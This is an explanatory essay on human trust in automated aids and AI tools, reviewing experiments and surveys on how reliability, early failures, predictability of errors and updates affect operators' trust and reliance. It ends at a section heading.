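The relationship between trust and reliability may not be linear. Lee and See report evidence that trust falls quite rapidly once reliability drops below a certain level, but the estimates of that level are 90%, 70% and 60%. The first comes from a study of time-critical fault management and the second from a study of a car navigation aid. Lee and See conclude that the level depends heavily on the system and the context.

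Most experiments could not find such a point. With two levels of reliability, as in the snowfall study, any result fits a straight line. With three levels, such as 60%, 80% and 100%, a researcher may see that trust falls faster between 80% and 60% than between 100% and 80%, but not whether it falls steadily or all at once at 75%. Averaging can also hide a sudden drop, because if each person loses trust suddenly but at a different level of reliability, the group average will decline smoothly.

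Sudden changes in behaviour are easier to explain, and they do not require any sudden change in trust. Schuler describes a decision rule, due to Yang (2024), for an operator who hears an alarm and can obey it, ignore it or check whether it is right. In a simple version, a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and checking always reveals the truth but costs *c* points. If the alarm is right with probability *p*, the expected scores are

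- obey without checking: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- ignore without checking: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
- check: 1 − *c*

Checking is therefore best when *p* is between *c*/2 and 1 − *c*/2. If checking loses the operator half a point, she should ignore alarms that are right less than 25% of the time, check those between 25% and 75%, and obey the rest without checking. An operator who follows this rule will switch from obeying every alarm to checking every alarm when *p* falls from 76% to 74%, although her trust may hardly have changed.

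The upper threshold also depends on the penalty for checking. It is 90% when checking loses 0.2 points, 70% when it loses 0.6 and 60% when it loses 0.8. So three laboratories could find three different thresholds simply because their penalties for checking differed. This may not explain the three estimates that Lee and See report, which concern trust. But a researcher who infers trust from use could easily mistake this kind of switch for a collapse of trust.

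Schuler's meta-analysis found something similar in behaviour. As alarms became more accurate, people more often obeyed them without checking, and this became more common than checking once about 70% of alarms were right. When the aid stayed silent, the crossover was near 60%. Both figures are approximate because the data on checking came from only three articles for alarms and two for silences.

A better-known figure of 70% comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. According to Schuler, they estimated that an imperfect aid did more good than harm when its reliability was above about 70%, and more harm than good when it was below that. The figure is about people's performance with the aid and doesn't directly measure their trust in it.

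70% is not a limit for every task either, because an aid's value depends on how well the operator would do without it. Schuler's crossing point for alarms is also about 70%, but this is probably a coincidence, because that figure is based on few studies and refers to the accuracy of alarms rather than of the whole aid.

All these figures describe systems whose reliability is constant. When reliability changes, trust may lag. Short cites *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, for the finding that people place too little trust in a system that starts out unreliable, even after it has improved.

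### Surveys of AI users

Surveys of people who use AI appear to contradict the experiments. AI tools have improved quickly and more people use them, but trust in them fell in one prominent survey and stayed level in another.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers each year about whether they use AI tools and trust their accuracy. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who used the tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted their accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. Stack Overflow has also published a similar fall in trust, from 40% to 29%. Those figures probably count only developers who "somewhat trust" the tools, excluding those who "highly trust" them (about 3% of respondents in 2025).

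In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, use of AI had risen but trust had stayed flat, and 81% of respondents wanted a human doctor involved in their care even if AI proved more reliable. This last result does not mean that people trust doctors more than a better machine, because respondents may want the AI involved too. They may expect a doctor and an AI together to do better than either alone, though that expectation can be wrong, as it was in the face-matching experiment. They may also want somebody who can explain a diagnosis and take responsibility for it.

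One reason trust could stay low while the tools improve is that people give better tools harder work. Suppose a coding tool is right on 90% of simple tasks and 60% of hard ones, and 80% of the tasks a developer gives it are simple. She sees it succeed 84% of the time. A year later, the tool is right on 93% of simple tasks and 66% of hard ones, but only 40% of her tasks are simple, so she sees it succeed about 77% of the time. If she now trusts it less, her trust reflects how well it does the work she gives it, but not its improvement on both kinds of task.

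People who use a tool every day see more of its errors. A developer who has tried an assistant twice may still judge it by its reputation, but after a month of correcting its code, they have a better idea of how often it is wrong. If this is why trust falls with use, trust may have been too high before, and the fall would bring it closer to the tool's capability.

The respondents may also have changed, because each survey draws a new set of people. As use spreads, the new users include many who had held out because they were sceptical, so average trust can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Small changes in wording or answer options can have a similar effect, and the two sets of Stack Overflow figures show how much the result depends on which answers are counted as trust.

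Finally, people may distrust the companies that make AI, or dislike what they expect it to do to jobs and schools. Lee and See would call this a judgement of purpose, which better performance may not improve. It seems more likely to explain the Quinnipiac poll, which asked the public about AI in general, than the Stack Overflow survey, which asked developers about accuracy. Harder tasks and longer experience more plausibly explain the developers' answers, but the published percentages are not enough to distinguish these causes from a change in who answered.

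Even a steep fall in trust from one year to the next would not show that developers trusted the older tools more than the newer ones. Developers rated the 2024 tools in 2024, and a partly different group rated the 2025 tools in 2025, on different work and probably by higher standards. To test that, a survey would need to give the same developers both tools, on the same tasks, and ask them to rate each one.

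## Early failures and slow recovery

A person's trust in a system depends on its past performance as well as how well it works now. Two operators with identical controllers may trust them differently because one controller broke down last week. So if a poor system improves until it is better than another, its users may still trust it less than the other because they remember how it used to perform.

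### The pasteurisation plant

The classic study of how trust changes from trial to trial is a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a fault stopped a pump from responding accurately to its setting.

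*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes trust rising slightly while the pump worked and dropping sharply after each fault. Trust then recovered over several trials but, according to Lee and See, not fully. Participants continued to trust the plant's other controllers, which were unrelated to the fault.

Participants were told to assess "the plant's performance based on four criteria", namely predictability, dependability, faith and trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) raises the concern that this wording led them to disregard everything except performance in their ratings.

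Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce with its coefficients. Slightly rounded, it is

trust = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × output − 0.013 × previous output.

"Previous" refers to the trial before. Output is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is 0 when the pump works and otherwise a code from 1 to 4, for average errors of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. If a fault of the largest size occurs and output somehow stays the same, the equation gives these changes in trust, in points on the ten-point scale:

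| | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial with the first fault** | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| **One trial later** | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| **Two trials later** | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| **Three trials later** | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| **In the long run** | 0 | −4.1 |

In practice a fault also lowers output, and each ten points of lost output takes another 0.6 points off trust straight away.

Lee and Moray tried adding events from two or three trials back to the equation, but the fit did not improve. Older events still affect trust through the previous trial's trust, 57% of which carries over. Even so, most of the drop after a brief fault is gone one trial later. The equation also returns trust to exactly its old level once the pump and the output are back to normal, so it cannot explain why recovery was incomplete.

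### Why distrust can sustain itself

Lee and See suggest that the participants may not have seen the pump working again. Distrust would have led them to switch to manual control, where they could not notice any improvement. This feedback loop depends on the type of automation. A system that marks possible targets on a display keeps marking them even when the operator ignores its advice, so she can still notice when it improves.

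A small difference in initial trust can grow in the same way. An operator who trusts a controller just enough to switch it on sees it work and trusts it more, while an operator who trusts it slightly less never tries it and so never sees it work.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled this loop mathematically. Whenever the controller's performance is visible, the operator updates a belief about its capability, and trust moves part of the way towards that belief. Self-confidence moves in the same way towards a belief about the operator's own capability. The operator changes modes only when the difference between trust and self-confidence exceeds a fixed margin, which they set at 0.27 on a scale where full capability is 1.

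Because of the margin alone, an operator needs more trust to return to the controller than to keep using it. Suppose her self-confidence is 0.60 and she is using the controller with a trust of 0.80. A fault lowers her trust to 0.30, more than 0.27 below her self-confidence, so she switches to manual. If her self-confidence stays the same, she will not switch back until her trust passes 0.87, although 0.80 was enough to keep her using it before the fault.

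Gao and Lee then simulated a controller that develops a fault and recovers. In one version, operators could always observe the controller, and in the other they could observe it only while using it. The simulated operators behaved alike in both versions until the controller recovered, then returned to it sooner if they could always observe it. Gao and Lee think this difference may explain why trust in Lee and Moray's pump never fully recovered, while participants in two other studies went back to their automation without delay.

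The explanation is plausible, but Gao and Lee discuss no experiment with people that tests it by comparing the two kinds of controller under otherwise identical conditions. They checked their model against 24 people running a later version of the plant, and it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how participants used the automation. But every trial began in automatic mode, so participants could always see how the controller was doing. The good fit therefore provides little evidence about what happens when they cannot.

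The abstract of Lee's (1992) dissertation on the pasteurisation plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Distrust can therefore also give operators more evidence about the automation, provided they leave the controller running. In the same plant, Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected manual control. They stayed in manual even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Some of the reluctance to go back to automation may thus have little to do with its past performance.

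Lee's dissertation also shows how closely use can follow trust over time. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. This is compatible with the weak correlation Patton found across people, because Lee's model follows each person from trial to trial.

### Failures move trust more than successes

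Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults, so their experiment could show little about how people respond to a steady mixture of right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants studied 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they then saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They learned whether this choice was correct, and so whether the aid had been right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

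| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of these changes, but a less reliable aid lowered trust more often. By the end, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

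Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even when an observer treats the two alike, so the asymmetry need not be an overreaction to bad news. Suppose someone keeps a running estimate of how often the aid is right, moving it 5% of the way towards 1 after each success and 5% of the way towards 0 after each failure. If her estimate is 0.75, a success raises it by 0.0125 and a failure lowers it by 0.0375, three times as much, because a failure is further from what she expected. Yang and colleagues found a ratio of about three, which is roughly what this observer would produce at the levels of trust their participants reported.

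Other comparisons in the experiment provide better evidence of bias. When participants had chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, they lost more trust if they followed it and got the answer wrong (5.0 points) than if they ignored it (3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias because the advice was equally bad in both cases. But people are more likely to follow an aid when they trust it more, and they then have more trust to lose, which may explain part of the difference.

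Participants also gained more trust when the aid was right and they had been wrong (1.9) than when both had been right (1.2). Yang and colleagues count this as a bias too, but it seems fairly sensible if trust is the expectation that a system will help. The aid improves the result when it corrects a mistake, but not when it confirms a right answer.

Lee and Moray's equation has no separate rates for gaining and losing trust. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can fall quickly and rise slowly while each equation remains easy to interpret.

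### How a better system can lag behind

A simpler model shows how history can lead operators to trust a less capable system more. Let trust *T* run from 0 to 1. It rises by 0.05(1 − *T*) after each success and falls by 0.20*T* after each failure. These rates are illustrative, and they make failures count four times as heavily as they would for the even-handed observer.

For a system that is right with probability *p*, trust settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

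0.05*p*(1 − *T*) = 0.20(1 − *p*)*T*, so *T* = *p* / (*p* + 4(1 − *p*)).

| Reliability | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-run trust** | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Suppose an operator has used two systems for a long time. One is 90% reliable, and her trust in it is about 0.69. The other has been right half of the time, and her trust in it is 0.20. An update then makes the second system perfect. After *n* more successes, her trust in it is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95*ⁿ*. This is 0.68 after 18 successes and 0.70 after 19, so she trusts the perfect system less than the 90% reliable one until the nineteenth success.

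The reversal occurs because trust changes gradually, and it would occur for any operator who learns from experience and doesn't know about the update, even if failures weighed no more than successes. If both had the same rate of 0.05, trust would settle at 0.90 for the 90% system and 0.50 for the 50% system. The updated system would then need 32 successes to catch up, which is longer than when failures weigh more, because the other system would be further ahead.

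Whether she is making a mistake depends on what she has reason to believe. If she has seen 50 trials at 50% and assumes that the system's reliability never changes, she should estimate it from the whole record, and that average would pass 90% only after more than 200 perfect trials. If she instead knows when the update happened, and thinks there was a 1% chance that it made the system perfect and a 99% chance that it changed nothing, then after nine successes in a row she should expect the system to be right about 92% of the time, because a 50% system is very unlikely to produce such a streak. If she still prefers the 90% system after fifteen successes, she is making a mistake, though a short-lived one.

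Faster learning would shorten the lag, but it would also make trust less stable. Raeth and Reising found this trade-off when they adapted Lee and Moray's equation to military pilots. They assumed that experienced pilots give more weight to the distant past than inexperienced ones do. In a simulated three-hour mission with seven system failures, the experienced pilot's trust fell to 19% of its maximum and the inexperienced pilot's to 14%, but the experienced pilot took about 17 minutes longer to get back to 90%. These figures follow from the assumption, not from observations of pilots.

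### An aid that improves over 300 trials

In the model, an operator who keeps watching an improving system eventually comes to trust it. In two experiments published in *Human Factors* in 2024, Rittenberg and colleagues tested whether this holds for people. Ninety-eight participants, mostly students at Dalhousie University in Canada, played a geologist judging soil acidity. On each trial, an automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange". Participants then saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and decided which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was always 51 to 49.

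After 25 practice trials without the aid, participants did six blocks of 50 trials. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. The instructions warned that accuracy could vary with the location of the soil, and each block began with a move to a new location. Participants got no feedback on whether their answers or the aid's were correct. Every ten trials, they rated their agreement that they could trust the system on a slider from 0 to 100.

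Trust fell after a delay when the aid got worse, but it also fell when the aid got better, and it kept falling up to the last block, in which the aid was always right. So people whose aid improved trusted it less when it was perfect than when it was no better than chance.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 49 more people and started the aid at 70% reliability. It reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that automation that will improve should be about 70% reliable when people first use it, though they say the figure may vary with the application. With only two starting points, the experiments cannot locate a threshold between 50% and 70%. The 50% starting point is also a special case, because an aid that is right half the time provides no information in a choice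 between two colours.

The gradual learning in the two-rate model does not explain the first result. Under that model, trust would drop to about 0.20 in the first block and then rise in every later block. But the model assumes that people notice each success, and these participants had no feedback. They could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they thought they saw, and even a perfect aid will often disagree with people who are often wrong.

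The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, which ran the experiments, offers a similar explanation on its website. It says people quickly learned that the aid was not worth considering, so they became less likely to check its performance and had no other sign that it had improved. In this version of the feedback loop, the aid stays visible but people stop paying attention to it. In both experiments, trust followed reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability to do the task, perhaps because they felt better able to judge the aid. This fits the idea that participants lacked a standard for judging it.

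### Would trust have fallen anyway?

Trust fell whether the aid got better or worse, so something other than reliability may have lowered it. People may come to trust any aid less over 300 nearly identical trials, out of boredom or because they expected more of it at the start. Testing this would require a group whose aid stayed at 50% throughout. If trust fell further in that group than in the group with the improving aid, the improvement raised trust, but not enough to offset the general decline; if it fell equally far in both, the improvement made no difference.

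The experiment that started at 70% reliability provides some evidence against a general downward drift in trust, because trust did not fall during the last three blocks, when the aid's reliability stayed at 100%. A drift that affected everyone equally also could not explain why trust rose with one improving aid and fell with another. But people may tire of a bad aid faster than of a good one, so a group whose aid stays at 50% reliability is still necessary.

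The comparison between the two starting points was not randomized, because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70% group separately and compared it with the earlier participants. In the first block, the new group trusted its 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% aid. This is another apparent reversal, but it may only reflect differences between the groups that existed from the outset.

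People still rated the perfect aid lower than the useless one, but the reason is uncertain. Their trust may have drifted down despite the improvement, in which case it might have fallen just as far with any other poor aid, or the early failures may have done lasting damage.

Participants still benefited from the aid despite their low ratings. When its reliability rose from 50% to 100%, their accuracy improved too, so they must have followed it on at least some trials. With the aid that started at 70%, trust was better calibrated, but participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even over 150 trials in which they could have scored 100% by following every recommendation.

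### Dependence can change when trust does not

Rittenberg and colleagues could only infer from accuracy that people were using the aid. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured use of the aid directly, with the same colours and the same rising and falling reliability. This time, participants answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Dependence was the share of disagreements with the aid in which they switched to its answer.

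Trust did not change significantly in either group. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the two differed significantly (*p* < 0.001). Final answers also became more or less accurate in line with the aid's reliability.

The flat trust ratings weaken the case for a reversal. In both studies, trust did not rise when an aid improved from 50% to 100%, but only Rittenberg and colleagues found that it fell. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may have changed how people saw the advice. Their participants also differed, coming from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The researchers recruited 139 people but analysed only 80, mainly because they excluded anyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time.

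Dependence could have followed the aid's reliability even if nobody noticed any change in it, although people may also have sensed the reliability without reporting it as trust. For example, a participant might feel sure on half of the trials and be right on 90% of those, but on only 60% of the rest. She switches to the aid's answer whenever they disagree and she feels unsure. An aid that is right 50% of the time disagrees with her equally often whether she is sure or not, so she switches in 50% of disagreements. A perfect aid disagrees only when she is wrong, and 20 of her 25 errors per 100 trials occur when she is unsure, so she switches in 80% of disagreements even though her rule and her trust have not changed.

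## Predictable errors and understandable systems

The aids in the previous experiments differed mainly in how often they were wrong. It also matters whether an operator can foresee the errors, because she can allow for a controller that is always wrong in the same way. According to Lee and See, two studies found that a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant one. Operators may therefore, sometimes rightly, put more trust in the system with the larger errors.

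### A pump that errs in different ways

The earlier of the two studies, Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), reports two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant like Lee and Moray's. Milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85°C counts as output, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste.

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes and repeats the design. The pump delivered exactly the rate requested, missed it by a constant amount, or missed it by a randomly varying amount. The display of the pump's rate was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, making nine combinations.

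In the original study, errors in the pump and errors in its display both affected trust. Trust tended to grow from run to run when the pump was accurate or its error was constant, but not when its error varied. This is consistent with operators gradually learning to allow for the constant error.

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component but, as in Lee and Moray's study, not to other components.

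Losing trust over a harmless error can be reasonable, because the error may be a sign of a more serious fault. Suppose one pump in five has a worn valve that will eventually spoil a batch. In any given week, a worn pump has a 30% chance of showing a harmless flicker in its flow, and a sound pump has a 3% chance. An operator who sees a flicker should raise her estimated probability of a worn valve from 20% to 71%, even though no milk has been lost. This would be a mistake only if she knew that the flicker had a harmless cause. In Jieun Lee's version of the experiment, participants were told that any variation in the pump was due to equipment problems, so they had some reason to take small errors seriously.

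### Faults that operators know about

Lee and See's other source for the claim is a 2000 study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, in which people managed faults under time pressure. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray's earlier paper, *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), suggests that trust depends on whether the operator expects the system's behaviour. Trust fell when the automation made an error, and also when it was right but the operator disagreed with it. An operator who has misread the situation sees a correct action as an unpredictable error.

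If trust falls because faults surprise people, warning them about a fault should help. According to Lee and See, a 1994 study by Riley found that people depend on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. They also report that trust declines during a lasting fault only until operators understand it and learn to accommodate it. Lee and Moray's equation cannot describe this recovery because it subtracts the same amount of trust for a fault of a given size, however well the operator has learned to manage it.

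Warnings can also lower trust. Jieun Lee describes a 2016 driving study by Hergeth and colleagues in which drivers who had read about an automated system's limitations trusted it less at first than drivers who had not. But in a 2019 study by Du and colleagues, drivers trusted the automation more when they received information before a failure than when they received it afterwards. These results are compatible if a warning lowers people's initial trust but also reduces how much trust they lose when the automation fails.

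### When the less accurate controller is more useful

Suppose controller A always overshoots its target by 10 units. Controller B is right on average, but its errors vary at random with a standard deviation of 4. Without operator correction, B is more accurate. But an operator who knows about A's bias can ask for 10 units less than she wants and get exactly the right result. She can't correct B this way because she can't predict its next error.

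The table shows the root-mean-square error when her correction is imperfect. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors extra weight.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 10 | 4 |
| **She subtracts 10 every time** | 0 | 4 |
| **She underestimates the bias and subtracts 7** | 3 | 4 |
| **She has time to subtract 10 in only half of the cases** | 7.1 | 4 |
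| **She always subtracts 10, but A undershoots by 10 in one case out of ten** | 6.3 | 4 |

A is the better choice only if its bias is noticeable, stable and correctable in time. The operator's estimate of the bias can be off by almost 4 units before she would do better with B. But even if her estimate is exact, she must correct A in more than 84% of cases. And if she always subtracts 10, A must undershoot in fewer than 4% of cases, because subtracting 10 then doubles the error.

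When these conditions hold, an operator who trusts A more than B is right to do so, because A is the more capable system for her purposes, although it is less accurate. This assumes that correcting for A's errors takes her little effort. If it takes attention away from more important work, B may still be better.

Her answers will also depend on how researchers ask about trust. In their questionnaire, Muir and Moray asked operators how far they trusted the pump to respond accurately and how far they trusted it overall. An operator who has learned to correct A could reasonably rate it low on the first question and high on the second.

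### What the failed replications tested

In Muir and Moray's study, trust was based first on faith, then on dependability, and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Jieun Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) tested this order and found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this one attempt to replicate the study, with the outcome "failed". *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported two more experiments, in which trust again did not begin with faith. Dependability was the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith became important later.

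These results count against the order that Muir and Moray reported, but they do not show whether predictable errors reduce trust less than unpredictable ones. The analysis compares operators' ratings of predictability with their ratings of overall trust. Dependability unsurprisingly matches overall trust best, because the questionnaire defines it as how far you can count on the pump to do its job, which is almost a definition of trust.

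The same experiments can still provide evidence about predictable errors, because they also varied the pump's faults. Jieun Lee's thesis describes what is probably the 2021 replication in detail. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba took part, but the analysis covers only nine because the other three let the plant crash. The constant error made the pump run 10% too fast, while the variable error had a standard deviation of 2%. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

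| | No error | Constant error | Variable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average trust, by error in the pump** | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| **Average trust, by error in the display** | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |

Variable errors in the display lowered trust most, which fits Muir and Moray's claim, and the difference in trust between the accurate display and the variable one was statistically significant. The pump results do not fit the claim. The large constant error lowered trust by 4 points and the small variable error did not lower it, though these differences were not significant. Trust also grew over successive runs when the pump's error varied but not when it was constant, the opposite of what Muir and Moray found.

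The participants may not have understood the constant error well enough to correct it. In interviews afterwards, nine of the twelve said they had noticed errors but could not say how the pump's errors differed from the display's. Participants also saved less of the milk when the pump's error was constant (91%) than when it varied (95%). One possible reason, which Jieun Lee mentions, is that the pump's default rate was 20 litres per second, whereas the original study's display showed 80. An error of 10% is 2 litres per second at the lower rate and 8 at the higher one, so the original operators may have found such an error easier to spot.

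This experiment had nine participants, and they could not identify the errors, so it is a weak test of the idea that people trust a machine whose errors they can predict. It does show that a constant error has no advantage merely because it is constant. The thesis also includes a driving-simulator study and a second pasteurisation experiment, and Jieun Lee concludes from the series that the type of failure has a relatively small effect on trust in process control. Muir and Moray's finding about constant and variable errors is therefore plausible but poorly confirmed.

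### Predictable and unpredictable partners in a game

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) compared predictable and unpredictable agents that performed about equally well on their own. Thirty people played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed the gun, and participants fired it and could take over the aiming at any time.

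In simulations without a human player, two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles and two about 30%. One agent in each pair was predictable because its aim was consistently off in one direction, such as above and to the right. The other's errors had no consistent direction. A fifth agent aimed perfectly. Participants played three 90-second rounds with each agent and rated their trust from 1 to 11 after each round.

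| Agent | Trust | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round spent aiming by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 10.6 | 98% | 1.0 |
| **70%, predictable** | 7.8 | 82% | 5.3 |
| **70%, unpredictable** | 6.3 | 72% | 10.6 |
| **30%, predictable** | 2.2 | 60% | 24.2 |
| **30%, unpredictable** | 2.2 | 58% | 27.7 |
| **None** | – | 64% | 25.1 |

Participants trusted the predictable 70% agent more than the unpredictable one, and this was justified because they destroyed more missiles with it and spent half as much time aiming by hand. Testing the agents without participants would have missed this difference and made the extra trust look like a bias.

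Predictability made no difference to trust in the two poor agents. Participants spent about as long aiming by hand with either agent as with none, so knowing which way the agent would miss saved them little work.

Participants rated the predictable 30% agent much lower than the unpredictable 70% one, so the experiment does not show people trusting a less accurate agent more. Predictability did not make up for a 40-point gap in accuracy. It might make up for a gap of 5 or 10 points, but testing that would require agents closer together in accuracy. The equal pairs are also only approximately equal, because Daronnat and colleagues matched them by checking that their simulated scores did not differ significantly, which could miss a small difference.

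### Updates that change the pattern of errors

An operator's knowledge of when a system errs may no longer hold after an update, even if the update makes the system more accurate. Bansal and colleagues drew attention to this problem in AI models in 2019. An update that preserves the user's sense of when the model errs is called compatible.

For example, an operator might process 800 printed forms and 200 handwritten ones with the help of a model that reads them. On her own, she would read 85% of each kind correctly. She has learned that the model is good with print and bad with handwriting, so she accepts its answers on printed forms and reads the handwritten ones herself. The table compares the original model with two possible updates, assuming she keeps to this rule.

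| | Printed forms right | Handwritten forms right | Model alone | Model and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 95% | 40% | 84% | 93% |
| **Update 1** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| **Update 2** | 97% | 62% | 90% | 94.6% |

Both updates raise the model's accuracy from 84% to 90%. Update 2 is compatible with what the operator has learned, and her results improve. Update 1 makes her results worse because it introduces new errors on the printed forms, which she does not check.

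She can partly adapt to Update 1 by accepting all of its answers, which gets 90% of the forms right, compared with the 93% she achieved with the original model. The original model's errors were concentrated in forms she could recognise and read herself, whereas Update 1's errors are spread evenly, so she cannot tell from a form when to be careful. Unless she finds another way to spot these errors, she should prefer the original model.

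She may know exactly how accurate both versions are and still have good reason to trust the less accurate one more, so her preference need not mean that her trust is lagging because of past failures. But she would be wrong to keep reading the handwritten forms herself after Update 1, since the new model reads them better than she does.

### Railway signallers and automatic route setting

The operators in these experiments had a few days at most to learn how a system behaves. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 railway signallers in four British control centres, all of whom had used a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years.

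ARS uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show in advance which route it will set, so signallers have to judge from experience when to intervene. They can switch it off, disable it on one section of track, or set a route before it does. A signaller who sets a route early because she expects ARS to choose badly is doing much the same thing as an operator who subtracts 10 from controller A.

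A researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening, though intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS".

Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who had intervened more than others at the same workstation with those who had intervened less. Those who intervened less reported more overall trust. They were also more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence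 in real safety-critical systems.

The researchers compared only eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened often. They tested 57 differences, one for each combination of 19 statements and three kinds of activity (monitoring, intervening and time not spent on signalling). About three would be significant by chance, and they found nine. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain any single difference. It is also unclear whether understanding leads signallers to intervene less, or whether signallers who rarely need to intervene conclude that they understand the system.

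The study also cannot show that competence matters less than understanding, because all the signallers used the same system and largely agreed about its competence. They all said it performed well under normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Since they rated its competence alike, competence cannot explain why some of them intervened more than others. If half the signallers had worked with a much worse version of ARS, its competence might well have been the main influence on their trust.

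Signallers could still use what they knew about ARS to decide when to depend on it. Most thought it less competent than themselves, and their overall trust in it was about neutral, but only one chose to work without it during the observations. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers may trust ARS in some situations and take control in others. A single rating of trust would not capture this functional specificity, and two signallers who gave the same rating might differ greatly in how well they knew when to step in.

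## Easy mistakes, false alarms and missed events

The railway signallers had years to learn where their system went wrong. An operator who is new to a system has to guess from the few errors she has seen, and some errors affect her trust more than others. She can therefore trust two systems differently even if they are wrong equally often.

### Errors on easy cases

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Some trials were easy to do unaided and others were difficult. In the first experiment, the aid's errors were all misses, which came on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. On difficult trials, participants whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more than those whose aid missed difficult targets. They also became more willing to report a target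 and performed worse overall.

In the second experiment, the aid made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. These errors were either misses or false alarms. Errors on easy trials again led people to distrust the aid and disagree with it on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first experiment, people trusted the aid that misses only easy targets less on difficult trials, even though it is the better of the two aids on those trials. It is also more useful overall, because people can correct its mistakes. Suppose there are 50 easy targets and 50 difficult ones, and each of two aids misses 20, one missing only easy targets and the other only difficult ones. An operator can find 95% of the easy targets and 60% of the difficult ones, and she reports a target whenever she or the aid detects it. She overlooks 1 of the 100 targets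 with the aid that misses easy ones, compared with 8 with the other aid.

### Is it reasonable to generalise from an easy mistake?

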